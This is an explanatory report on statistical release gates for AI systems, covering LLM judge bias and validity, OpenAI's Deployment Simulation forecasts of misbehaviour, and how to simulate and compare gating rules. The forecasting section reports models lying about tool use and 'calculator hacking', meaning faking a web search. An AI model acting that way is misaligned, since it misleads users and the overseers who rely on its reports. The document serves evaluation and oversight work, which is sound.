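Judges from the same company as a candidate may have this kind of bias. In *GAUGE*, an audit of evaluation gates, Amazon researchers Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 grade the same agents. GPT-5.5 was harsher overall, but the gap between the two judges' scores was 0.75 points wider, on a seven-point scale, for agents built on Claude models than for other agents. The researchers interpret the wider gap as self-preference by the Claude judge. Comparing only two judges cannot establish which one was biased, but switching between them could reverse a close decision.

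A bad judge can also look competent. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) describe and simulate a gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. They tested two judges on RAGBench, a public collection of such answers. Each judge scored 1,200 answers, 100 from each of 12 datasets, on how well they kept to the documents supplied with the question. The researchers compared the scores with RAGBench's labels, which came from language models that the benchmark's creators had calibrated against human annotators.

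AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well each judge ranked the answers. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen faithful answer higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, reached 0.603, and the stronger one, GPT-4o, 0.783. The cheap judge always returned correctly formatted scores with plausible explanations, so nothing in its output revealed how poorly it ranked answers. Both models were old by the time of the study, and newer judges may do better.

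A gate needs pass-or-fail verdicts as well as a ranking, so Zeloni and colleagues also compared verdicts with the labels, using their gate's threshold of 0.8. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and labels when both are coded as 1 or 0. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. For the stronger judge, the coefficient ranged from 0.040 to 0.618 across datasets. If half the answers are faithful and the judge recognizes faithful and unfaithful answers equally well, its verdicts would be correct 52 percent of the time at the low end and 81 percent at the high end. Each dataset has only 100 cases, so chance accounts for some of the spread, but probably not most of it.

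The threshold was part of the problem. On the DelucionQA dataset, the stronger judge ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.800, but the agreement between its verdicts and the labels was only 0.166. A different threshold could probably have made better use of that ranking. Moving the threshold would help less on the dataset with the lowest agreement, where the AUROC was only 0.630.

Zeloni and colleagues therefore require a new check for every domain before a judge's scores can block a release, and another whenever the judge model changes. Each check uses at least 100 cases that two people have labelled independently. A hundred cases are enough to identify a judge that is close to guessing, but far too few to detect a 3-point difference in sensitivity between two versions.

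### Measuring the wrong thing

An accurate judge is of little use if it is told to grade the wrong quality. Bodhwani and colleagues studied gates in which one language model plays a customer, another grades the conversation, and the developer promotes the agent with the higher score. Such gates often rely on customer satisfaction, which researchers can check against human ratings. Bodhwani and colleagues asked whether the agent had also completed the tasks of satisfied customers.

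Most of the conversations came from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle retail and airline requests. Success depends mostly on whether the agent took the required actions and left the database in the correct state. Three people rated 150 transcripts without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. They rated 40 as satisfactory, but the agent had failed the task in 23 of those, or 57.5 percent. The failure rate among all 150 was 57.3 percent, so a satisfactory rating did not lower the estimated risk of failure.

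With only 40 conversations, the 57.5 percent could be off by about 15 points in either direction. However, satisfaction and success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.15) across all 150 transcripts, so a strong positive relation is unlikely. The raters also scored respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return, and none of these scores tracked success either.

Checking the judge against people would not have exposed the problem, because two language models reproduced the panel's satisfaction ratings with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83, about as closely as the human raters agreed with one another. The judges predicted satisfaction well, but satisfaction was the wrong quality to measure if the developer wanted completed tasks. The same scores might be suitable for a product meant to provide pleasant conversation.

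Bodhwani and colleagues also tested a judge that was given the customer's goal and the agent's actions and told to consider whether the agent had followed company policy and resolved the request. Across the larger set of roughly 3,700 transcripts, 40.2 percent of conversations failed, compared with 20.0 percent of those this judge accepted. Another judge rated only satisfaction and was given neither the goal nor the actions. Of the conversations it accepted, 32.7 percent failed, and its AUROC for task success was 0.49. The judges differed in both instructions and evidence, so the comparison doesn't establish which mattered more.

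A gate decides whether to release an agent, so it can use scores averaged over many conversations, which are more reliable than single scores. The better-informed judge's average scores ranked 25 agent configurations almost in order of their success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was this high largely because the agents varied widely in ability. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge preferred the worse agent in 31 percent of pairs, compared with under 1 percent when the difference was larger. Some of these preferences may have been correct, because the success rates were also uncertain, having been measured on small samples. Choosing the worse of two similar agents does less harm, but successive versions of a product are often about this similar.

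Averaging four judges' scores left the error rate on close pairs at 31 percent, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to choose when the score difference was within its sampling noise reduced the rate to 14.8 percent on the remaining pairs. A deployment gate that followed this approach would refer close cases to a better test.

An analyst can simulate a wrong measure by giving each candidate two qualities, one that the test measures and one that matters after release, and choosing the correlation between them. If the correlation is zero, the gate releases acceptable and unacceptable candidates at the same rate at any threshold. The analyst needs the correlation across candidates, which may differ from the correlation across conversations. Bodhwani and colleagues ran another experiment with 12 variants of one agent, some of them deliberately impaired. The satisfaction-only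 score had a correlation of 0.35 with task success, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few variants. A developer also needs a record of past changes to answer the separate question of whether a gain in score predicts a gain for users.

### Test conditions unlike real use

Even a correct measure can be misleading if the test covers an unusual mix of cases. In Qiu's coding tests, choosing repositories with equal probability, regardless of their size, lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points compared with the full benchmark. Failure rates can differ much more between a handwritten safety test and millions of real conversations, because developers often choose test prompts that are likely to cause failures. A model that fails on 10 percent of such prompts might fail on one ordinary request in 10,000 or one in a million.

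OpenAI has tried to reduce this difference with a method called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write a reply to replace the old model's. Another model then checks the new replies for misbehaviour. The share of replies that contain a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

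After release, the researchers grade the new model's real replies with the same judge and instructions they used on the test replies. This isolates the effect of the test conditions, but it also means that a successful forecast predicts only the rate of lying the judge will detect. If the judge misses half of all lies in both settings, the forecast can match the detected rate exactly and still understate lying by half.

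The main trial covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The researchers registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before they had looked at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies, with the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

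| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search.

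Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The two tests had nine kinds of disallowed content in common. Across three successive releases, the rates of these kinds of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six cases Challenging Prompts got wrong involved extremism, where it recorded no violations by any of the models and so predicted no change.

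The advantage is smaller for a developer who doesn't know in advance which rates will change substantially. Across all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, Deployment Simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. Deployment Simulation also forecast the actual rates under GPT-5.4 better in six of the nine categories. The statistical test favoured Deployment Simulation (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

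Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 was a harder baseline to beat. Deployment Simulation did better than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (*p* = 0.66). A few categories largely determined the average because the scoring method gave more weight to common misbehaviour. Deployment Simulation did much better on lying about tools, but this was roughly cancelled by doing much worse on fabricated facts, and it also did worse on calculator hacking. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

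Even so, a deployment gate could not rely on the previous model's rates alone, because they don't depend on the new model's behavior and so can't show that it is worse. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. But it also predicted a sharp fall in calculator hacking, and the rate more than tripled. A gate using that forecast with a hypothetical limit of 20 incidents per 100,000 replies would have wrongly passed GPT-5.4 on this measure.

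Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, by having GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to its own users' conversations and comparing the result with its real behaviour. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, instead of 21 for calculator hacking. An agent's access to tools is the hardest part to copy, because files and websites change and an untested model could do real damage with live tools. In a separate experiment with coding agents, another language model generated the tools' responses using past records and a copy of the code. A model then did no better than chance at distinguishing these simulated runs from real ones.

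*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or 6.7. In a gate simulation, an analyst could simulate such errors by multiplying each candidate's true rate by a random factor, occasionally a very large one. Adding a fixed number of points would make little sense when some rates are a hundred times as high as others.

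Models also see fewer signs that they are being tested in regenerated conversations, but these conversations cannot reveal very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The old conversations may also differ from those people will have with a more capable model. Developers still need tests that deliberately try to cause catastrophic failures.

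Deployment Simulation serves a different purpose from the simulations used to choose a threshold. It imitates the use of one real candidate to obtain a better proxy score, and the candidate's ground truth remains unknown. A threshold simulation compares rules on synthetic candidates. A developer could use Deployment Simulation to produce the score and a threshold simulation to help decide how high or low that score must be for release.

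## How is a simulation of deployment gates built?

An analyst can calculate the exact error rates of a gate that uses a single normally distributed score, as in the earlier example, without a simulation. Most real gates combine several scores or refer some candidates for review. Few of these have usable formulas for their error rates, so the analyst has to estimate the rates by running the gates on synthetic candidates.

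### Planning the study

A simulation is an experiment, so it needs a design before anyone writes code. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017), a tutorial for medical statisticians, recommends settling five elements in advance: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures (ADEMP). An estimand is the quantity being estimated, but a gate produces a decision rather than an estimate, so the analyst has to define the correct decision for each candidate. The methods are the competing rules, and the performance measures are their operating characteristics, meaning how often each rule leads to a release, a hold or a wrong decision.

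Zeloni and colleagues' simulation of their gate for document question-answering systems fits this scheme. The gate compares a new version of a system with the current one.

| Element | Question for the analyst | Zeloni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | What should the results help decide? | Whether the gate promotes fewer worsened versions than a simple comparison of pass rates, and at what cost |
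| Data-generating mechanisms | How do candidates and scores arise? | The new version's true pass rate is 5 points lower than the current version's, equal to it or 5 points higher; each version faces 20 to 200 test cases |
| Estimand or other target | What is the correct decision? | Promote a version unless it is worse |
| Methods | Which rules compete? | The simple comparison and two settings of the gate |
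| Performance measures | Which outcomes count? | The shares of versions promoted, sent to review and blocked |

The simple rule promotes a new version if its observed pass rate is at most 3 percentage points below the current version's. The gate estimates the probability that the new version's true pass rate is more than 3 percentage points below the current version's, and blocks the new version if that probability is at least 80 percent. One setting sends the version to review if the probability is between 50 and 80 percent, and the other does so if it is between 40 and 80 percent.

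### The procedure

1. **State the decision.** List what the gate can do with a candidate, define the standard that makes a candidate acceptable, and say how much worse a false release is than a false hold.
2. **Draw candidates with known true quality.** Label each one acceptable or unacceptable by comparing its quality with the standard.
3. **Generate scores from a measurement model.** Add sampling noise, judge errors and any other errors to the true quality. Keep this step separate from the previous one, so that you can change the test without changing the candidates.
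4. **Apply every rule to the same candidates.** Give the rules the scores but not the true quality.
5. **Record the errors.** Count false releases, false holds, correct decisions and referrals.
6. **Repeat across conditions.** Vary the assumptions about candidates and tests over their plausible ranges.
7. **Report the uncertainty.** Give each error rate with its Monte Carlo standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary if the analyst ran the simulation again with different random numbers.

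In pseudocode, for rules that the analyst compares at the same release share:

```
set the standard, the rules and the release share to match
set the random seed once

for each condition:
    draw tuning candidates and their scores
    for each rule:
        choose the threshold that releases the agreed share

    draw new test candidates with true quality Q
    label each one acceptable if Q meets the standard
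    generate scores S from Q and the measurement model

    for each rule:
        decide on every test candidate using S alone
        count false releases, false holds and referrals
        calculate error rates and their standard errors

    for each pair of rules:
        calculate the difference and its standard error
```

Morris and colleagues warn against letting a method use information that is available in the simulation but would not be in practice. For example, if a gate adjusts its threshold to the base rate, it should use the developer's estimate of the base rate, not the true value set in the simulation. Otherwise the gate will seem to perform better than it could in use.

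### The precedent in clinical trials

Drug regulators already consider simulated error rates when they assess a trial's design. In an adaptive trial, researchers examine the data partway through and may then stop early, enlarge the trial or drop a dose, following rules they set in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) warns that changing the sample size based on interim results can more than double the false-positive rate if the final analysis ignores the change. The International Council for Harmonisation, a body of regulators and drug companies, opened this draft for comment in June 2025. The FDA's earlier guidance on adaptive designs dates from December 2019.

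When no formula gives a clinical trial's false-positive rate, the company sponsoring the trial simulates many trials of a drug that has no effect and estimates the rate as the share that give a positive result. This corresponds to a gate's false-release rate. The company also simulates trials of an effective drug to estimate power, the share of trials that detect the effect, which corresponds to the share of acceptable candidates that a gate releases.

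FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), another draft, describes trials that succeed if the probability of a sufficient benefit exceeds a threshold. For complicated designs, sponsors use simulations to find a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at the agreed level, typically 2.5 percent.

Some drug trials combine new data with earlier evidence and don't fix the false-positive rate. For these, the FDA suggests using simulation to estimate how often the drug really works when a trial concludes that it does. One minus this proportion corresponds to the proportion of a gate's releases that are unacceptable. The result depends on the assumed mix of effective and ineffective drugs, so the FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which the trial's decision rule uses, from the design prior, from which the simulation draws the true effects.

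A gate simulation needs the same distinction between the distribution used to set the threshold and the one used to draw candidates. In the normal-score example, the threshold of 1.81 assumes that candidates have an average quality of 0, in which case 5 percent of releases are unacceptable. If the analyst keeps that threshold but draws candidates with an average quality of −1, about 18 percent of releases are unacceptable. An analyst who used the same distribution for both purposes would never see failures caused by wrong assumptions.

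The E20 draft says sponsors should include a benchmark design with well-understood properties, show that their scenarios cover the plausible range, and record the random-number seed. They should also describe a few individual simulated trials to show reviewers how the rules work in particular cases. Because sponsors cannot simulate every set of conditions under which a drug has no benefit, the draft calls for additional justification for designs whose false-positive rate can be understood only through simulation.

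The case for relying on simulation is weaker for AI gates than for clinical trials. Trials assign treatments at random and often measure patients' outcomes directly, so their designers know a good deal about how the data will arise. An AI developer may not know how biased its scores are. FDA also treats a simulation as evidence about a trial's design, and the sponsor still has to run the trial on patients.

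### Choices that most affect the answer

Zeloni and colleagues fixed the true change in each scenario, so they could report how often the gate promoted a version that was 5 points worse without assuming how common such versions are. With 200 test cases, the stricter setting promoted 22.2 percent of worsened versions, 76.2 percent of unchanged ones and 99.4 percent of improved ones. The share of promoted versions that are worse than the ones they replaced does depend on the mix of submissions. If a fifth of submitted versions were worse and the rest were evenly divided between unchanged and improved, that share would be about 6 percent. If half were worse, with the rest still evenly divided, it would be 20 percent.

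Two groups of candidates with the same base rate can produce very different results, depending on how close their quality is to the standard. The table shows the results of applying a threshold of 1.81 to two invented groups, in each of which half the candidates are unacceptable. The standard is 0, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1.

| Quality of candidates | False-release rate | False-hold rate | Unacceptable share of releases |
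|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half at −0.1, half at 0.1 | 2.8% | 96% | 39% |
| Half at −2, half at 2 | 0.007% | 43% | 0.01% |

An analyst who simulates only obvious failures and successes will get results like those in the second row. Successive versions of a mature product are probably more like the first group, although releasing a candidate that barely misses the standard does less harm. The simulation should therefore count false releases and record how far each released candidate falls below the standard.

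Rare, very large errors can matter more than ordinary noise. Suppose 1 percent of tests malfunction, and the noise in those tests has a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1. A candidate with a quality of −2 then passes the 1.81 threshold 0.23 percent of the time, about 33 times as often as it would if no tests malfunctioned. An analyst who matched the overall variance but assumed normal noise would estimate a pass rate of only about 0.03 percent.

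These malfunctions also change which rule is best. If true quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the risk that a candidate is unacceptable at first falls as its score rises, to about 2.4 percent at a score of 3.3. The risk then rises to 4.6 percent at a score of 4 and 35 percent at a score of 10, because the most extreme scores come mainly from broken tests. A good gate would therefore refer a candidate with an implausibly high score instead of releasing it. An analyst who simulated only normal noise would not discover this.

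When a gate uses several scores, the analyst has to decide how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose a conjunctive rule, which releases only candidates that pass every test, uses two tests, and a particular unacceptable candidate has a 10 percent chance of passing each one. The candidate passes both 1 percent of the time if the errors are independent, 3.2 percent if they are normal with a correlation of 0.5, and 10 percent if they are identical. Correlation also weakens a composite rule, which averages the scores. Averaging four tests halves the noise if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only about a fifth if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

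Two tests' scores can be correlated even when their errors are independent. In the normal-score example, the scores of two such tests would have a correlation of 0.5 across candidates, because both tests measure the same quality. An analyst who used 0.5 as the correlation between errors would greatly underestimate how useful the second test is.

Errors can also be correlated between versions. Developers usually run the old and new versions on the same test cases, so a difficult set of cases lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them. Zeloni and colleagues simulated the two versions' results independently, and their gate also assumes independence. They expect shared test cases to make the gate err toward review and blocking, but their simulation doesn't test this.

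The amount of noise in a test score often depends on the candidate's quality. With 200 test items, the standard error of a pass rate is 2.1 points for a candidate with a true rate of 90 percent, but 0.7 points for one with a true rate of 99 percent. If the analyst added normal noise of 2.1 points to every candidate, the better one would score above 100 percent about a third of the time. Drawing the number of passed items from a binomial distribution avoids this problem.

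Test results may also be noisier for bad candidates, for instance if an unreliable agent behaves very differently from one run to the next. If the noise for a candidate with a quality of −2 has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the candidate passes the 1.81 threshold 2.8 percent of the time instead of 0.007 percent. A simulation that estimates the noise only from good candidates would then understate how often bad ones pass.

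Several of these assumptions interact. The correlation of errors, for example, affects a conjunctive rule but has no effect on a gate with one score. Morris and colleagues therefore prefer to test every combination of settings when possible. Five assumptions with three settings each produce 243 conditions. If simulating them all takes too long, they suggest changing one assumption at a time, predicting the result for an untried combination, and then simulating it to check the prediction. They also advise against averaging results over different true values, because the average would depend on which conditions the analyst included and could hide the one in which a gate fails.

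Ideally, the plausible settings come from records of past candidates. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 published simulation studies. Of the 97 that generated data from a mathematical model, 69 did not base any of the model's values on real data.

### Numerical accuracy

A simulated error rate is an estimate. Its Monte Carlo standard error has the same formula as the standard error of a test score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), but here *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of independent candidates.

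A rate of 5 percent estimated from 1,000 candidates has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so an approximate 95 percent interval runs from 3.6 to 6.4 percent. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take 47,500 candidates.

Here *n* is the number of candidates in the rate's denominator, which may be much smaller than the number simulated. If the analyst draws 1,000 candidates and 20 percent are unacceptable, the false-release rate is based on only 200 of them. A rate of 5 percent then has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The analyst can draw extra unacceptable candidates to estimate this rate more precisely, but must then give unacceptable candidates less weight when calculating the unacceptable share of releases.

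The standard error formula also requires independent results. If the simulated judge has a bias that affects every candidate in a run, a run of 100,000 candidates contains only one draw of that bias. The analyst then has to repeat the run many times, drawing a new bias each time, and calculate the standard error from the variation between runs.

Regulators ask for more precise estimates of an error rate when the error is serious. The E20 draft says that 100,000 or more simulated trials per scenario may be needed to estimate the false-positive rate, but that fewer may be enough to estimate power. At a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent, 100,000 trials give a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. Morris and colleagues found that, of the 100 studies they reviewed, 93 did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors and only four justified their number of repetitions.

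As with an agent that passes every test scenario, the formula gives a standard error of zero when the simulation records no errors. The analyst can instead ask how high the true rate could be while still leaving a 5 percent chance of seeing no errors in *n* draws. Solving

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*. Zero events in 1,000 draws is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

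This bound helps interpret the results in *How often do “reasonable” scoring rules approve unsafe clinical AI?* (2026), which simulated 1,000 clinical AI tools. In its main scenario, a gate that checked five kinds of evidence separately released no unsafe tools. About 30 percent of the tools were high-risk, with a 35 percent chance of being unsafe, and the rest had a 15 percent chance, so only about 210 would have been unsafe. Zero false releases among 210 is compatible with a false-release rate of up to 1.4 percent, even if every assumption in the simulation is correct. The study also calculated bootstrap intervals by repeatedly resampling the simulated results, but these can't show the uncertainty here because every resample of results with no false releases also has none.

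If the measurement model gives a formula for each candidate's chance of passing, the analyst can average those chances over the simulated candidates instead of drawing scores. This estimates the same error rate with less random error, which is useful when the rate is very low. A candidate with a 0.007 percent chance of release contributes exactly that amount, whereas drawing scores would release it about once in 14,000 attempts.

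Some rules also make their own random draws. Zeloni and colleagues' gate estimated the probability that a version was worse from 121 random samples, which gives a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points near the stricter setting's 40 percent cutoff. Simulating more candidates would not reduce this noise. If the gate uses the same number of samples in practice, the noise affects real decisions, so the simulation should include it.

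Morris and colleagues recommend setting the random number generator's seed once at the start and storing its state before each repetition, so that the analyst can reproduce an unexpected result. Careless seeding can cause repetitions to share random numbers, which makes the reported standard errors wrong. Analysts could also try many seeds and report the one that favours their rule. Zeloni and colleagues state that they fixed their seeds in an earlier pilot and did not search for them.

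### Comparing rules fairly

Applying two rules to the same candidates makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually difficult set of candidates affects both. Suppose that one rule has a false-release rate of 10 percent, and that a stricter version, using the same score and a higher threshold, has a rate of 9 percent. With 1,000 separate unacceptable candidates for each rule, the 1-point difference has a standard error of 1.3 points and would often be invisible. If both rules decide on the same 1,000 candidates, they disagree on only about 1 percent of them, and the standard error falls to

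√((0.01 − 0.01²)/1,000) = 0.3 points.

Separate draws would need about 17 times as many candidates to reach the same precision. Zeloni and colleagues used shared draws to compare the two settings of their gate, so the differences in results came only from the review threshold.

Even when two rules are tested on the same simulated draws, the comparison is unfair if one makes fewer false releases simply because it is stricter. The clinical AI study therefore compared its gate with a rule that averaged the evidence scores, with the threshold set to release the same share of tools as the gate. It also included a looser averaging rule that released about 2.2 times as many. Comparing the gate with this looser rule can't show whether averaging is worse than the gate's separate checks, because loosening the gate would also have increased its false releases.

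Matching the release share also lets the analyst say which rule is better without knowing how serious each type of error is. If two rules release the same number of candidates from the same pool, the one with fewer false releases must also have fewer false holds, because it releases acceptable candidates in place of unacceptable ones. Matching on the false-hold rate works just as well, and suits a developer who has already decided how many good candidates it is willing to hold. The analyst should redo the match in every condition, as the clinical AI study did when it varied the noise.

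A match between rules at one point may not hold at others, so the analyst can also plot each rule's false-release rate against its false-hold rate over all thresholds. If one rule's curve is lower everywhere, that rule is better however the two errors are weighted. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much worse a false release is than a false hold. A developer who knows this ratio can set each rule's threshold to minimize its expected loss, then compare those losses.

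The analyst should tune thresholds on one set of simulated candidates and measure error rates on another, which takes only more computing time to generate. If the analyst sets a threshold just above the highest score among 200 unacceptable candidates, the rule makes no false releases among those 200, but only because the analyst chose the threshold to exclude them. With continuous scores, the expected false-release rate on new unacceptable candidates is 1/201, or about 0.5 percent. The same problem arises when the analyst tries dozens of rules and reports the best one, since it probably owes part of its lead to luck.

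### Checking the code

Morris and colleagues recommend including methods with known properties in a simulation, because a small coding error can completely change the results. For a gate, the analyst can begin with the normal-score example. With 10,000 candidates and a threshold of 1.81, the code should release about 10 percent of candidates, with a false-release rate close to 1 percent. About 5,000 candidates are unacceptable, so the Monte Carlo standard error of the false-release rate is 0.14 points, and a rate outside 0.7 to 1.3 percent would suggest a mistake.

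This check misses a common error, confusing the standard deviation of a normal distribution with its variance, because both equal 1 here. Statisticians usually write the variance, but some software takes the standard deviation, and Morris and colleagues have seen good programmers mix up the two. The analyst should repeat the check with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.72, which should give a false-release rate of 1.3 percent. If the code mistakenly uses the variance, 0.25, as the standard deviation, the rate will be about 0.01 percent, making the gate look much safer than it is.

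Exact results are also available under a normal model when a gate's score measures something other than the outcome. In Schultzberg's customer-support example, a change needs a test gain of at least 2.94 points to ship when the test's standard error is 1 point. Simulation code with the same inputs should release about 14 percent of changes. Of the changes with test gains very close to 2.94 points, about 10 percent should fail to improve the outcome for users.

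Readers can also check published results with approximate formulas. For example, a normal approximation predicts how often an unchanged version should pass the simple rule in Zeloni and colleagues' simulation.

| Test cases per version | Predicted share promoted | Reported share promoted |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 59% | 59.7% |
| 30 | 58% | 56.3% |
| 50 | 67% | 67.9% |
| 100 | 77% | 76.6% |
| 200 | 83% | 82.1% |

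Every reported share is within about one Monte Carlo standard error of the prediction. The formula also predicts the jump between 30 and 50 cases, which comes from the rule's 3-point margin. With 30 cases, each case is worth 3.3 points, so the new version is not promoted if it passes even one fewer than the old version. With 50 cases, each is worth 2 points, so the new version can pass one fewer and still be promoted.

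Once the code reproduces these results, the analyst can add features that have no formula, such as several correlated scores, occasional test failures or human review. Adding them one at a time makes it easier to find the cause of an unexpected result. Turning off a new feature should restore the earlier numbers.

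## Which kinds of gating rule have done better in simulation?

Published simulations of gates for AI systems mostly compare rules at the settings their designers chose, so the rule with fewer false releases may just be stricter. The published figures often contain enough detail to check whether it is. The rules that do better usually use information that the others don't.

### Estimating the probability that a version is worse

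Zeloni and colleagues designed their gate for small test sets, where an observed pass rate can be far from the true one. For each group of test cases, the gate treats all true pass rates as equally likely before the test and updates on the results. If a version passes *k* of *n* cases, its true pass rate has a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution. For example, after 45 passes out of 50, there is a 95 percent probability that the true rate is between roughly 79 and 96 percent.

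The gate draws 121 possible pass rates for each version from these distributions, weighting the groups by size. The regression risk is the share of draws in which the new version's pass rate is more than 3 points below the old version's. The gate blocks the new version if this risk reaches 80 percent. It refers the version for review at 40 percent under the stricter setting and at 50 percent under the laxer one.

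In the simulation, the old version's true pass rate was 90 percent on general questions, 85 percent on specialized ones and 80 percent on critical ones. Any change in the new version applied equally to all three groups. The researchers simulated 1,000 pairs of tests for each size of change at each of five test sizes. The table gives the results for 100 test cases, where the simple rule allowed a 3-point drop in the observed score.

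| New version | Simple rule: promoted | Stricter setting: promoted | Sent to review | Blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 points worse | 38.4% | 29.9% | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| Unchanged | 76.6% | 70.0% | 25.2% | 4.8% |
| 5 points better | 97.7% | 95.9% | 4.0% | 0.1% |

The stricter setting promotes fewer versions that are worse, but also fewer that are unchanged or improved. A developer could get much the same result from the simple rule by tightening its margin. Under a normal approximation, a simple rule that allowed a drop of at most 2 points would promote 31 percent of worse versions, 70 percent of unchanged ones and 96 percent of improved ones. These estimates are within simulation error of the stricter setting's results.

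Zeloni and colleagues did not report a comparison at matched error rates, but the same approximation can predict one for every test size. In the last column below, the simple rule's margin is adjusted so that the rule promotes the same share of unchanged versions as the stricter setting. Where no whole number of test cases gives an exact match, the prediction is interpolated between the two nearest margins.

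| Test cases per version | Unchanged versions promoted by either rule | Worse versions promoted, stricter setting | Worse versions promoted, adjusted simple rule (predicted) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 51.4% | 33.0% | 35% |
| 30 | 52.7% | 35.1% | 32% |
| 50 | 60.7% | 34.5% | 33% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 29.9% | 31% |
| 200 | 76.2% | 22.2% | 24% |

Each rule does slightly better at some sizes, and both average about 31 percent, so the stricter setting is another point on the same trade-off. For tests of a given size, the regression risk depends almost entirely on the observed difference in pass rates, so a limit on the risk works like a limit on the difference. The laxer setting is nearly identical to the simple rule because the risk of a 3-point decline reaches 50 percent when the new version scores about 3 points lower. Across the five test sizes, the laxer setting promoted 29.8 to 43.9 percent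 of worse versions, compared with 29.3 to 41.8 percent for the simple rule.

The probability calculation is still useful to a developer whose test sizes vary, because it automatically adjusts the margin to each size. Under the stricter setting, a new version has to score about as well as the old one on a 20-case test, but can score about 2 points lower on a 200-case test.

On small tests, a much lower limit on the risk would block most unchanged versions and many improved ones. With 100 cases, a rule that promoted only versions with a regression risk below 5 percent would promote about 3 percent of worse versions, about 15 percent of unchanged versions and about half of improved ones. Adding test cases makes it less likely that a rule will promote a worse version or block an improved one, as the rows for 100 and 200 cases show.

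Human review can also reduce both errors, because reviewers bring new information. If they judged every referred version correctly, the gate with 100 cases would still release 29.9 percent of worse versions but would release 95.2 percent of unchanged ones. Zeloni and colleagues did not simulate the reviewers, so the size of this benefit is unknown. Sending borderline versions to the same reviewers would also improve the simple rule.

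### Conservative bounds and abstention

A gate can also account for uncertainty by comparing the threshold with the unfavourable end of a confidence interval. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes such a gate for AI workflows in companies and describes a pilot at a global bank. One requirement in the pilot was that credit memos use at least 70 percent of the passages they cite. If graders check 100 independent citations, at least 79 must be used for the lower end of the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, to reach 70 percent.

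A workflow with a true rate of exactly 70 percent would pass this gate about 3 percent of the time. If the gate used the raw score, the same workflow would pass more than half the time. However, the gate also rejects more workflows that are only somewhat better than required. A workflow with a true rate of 80 percent would pass about 65 percent of the time instead of almost always. The bound is a guard band that widens when the test is small, so using it is also a way of choosing a stricter threshold.

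A rule can improve the trade-off by measuring an error that other rules leave uncorrected. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate for agents that propose changes to themselves. The gate combines a lower confidence bound on the measured gain with an upper bound on the evaluator's optimism, which it estimates from a separate calibration sample. In simulation, the gate accepted no harmful changes in any of the nine conditions that satisfied its assumptions. The 95 percent upper limit on the true rate of harmful acceptances was about 0.1 percent in each condition, which implies roughly 3,000 runs per condition. The paper presents this as a test of the statistics, not as evidence that the gate improves real agents.

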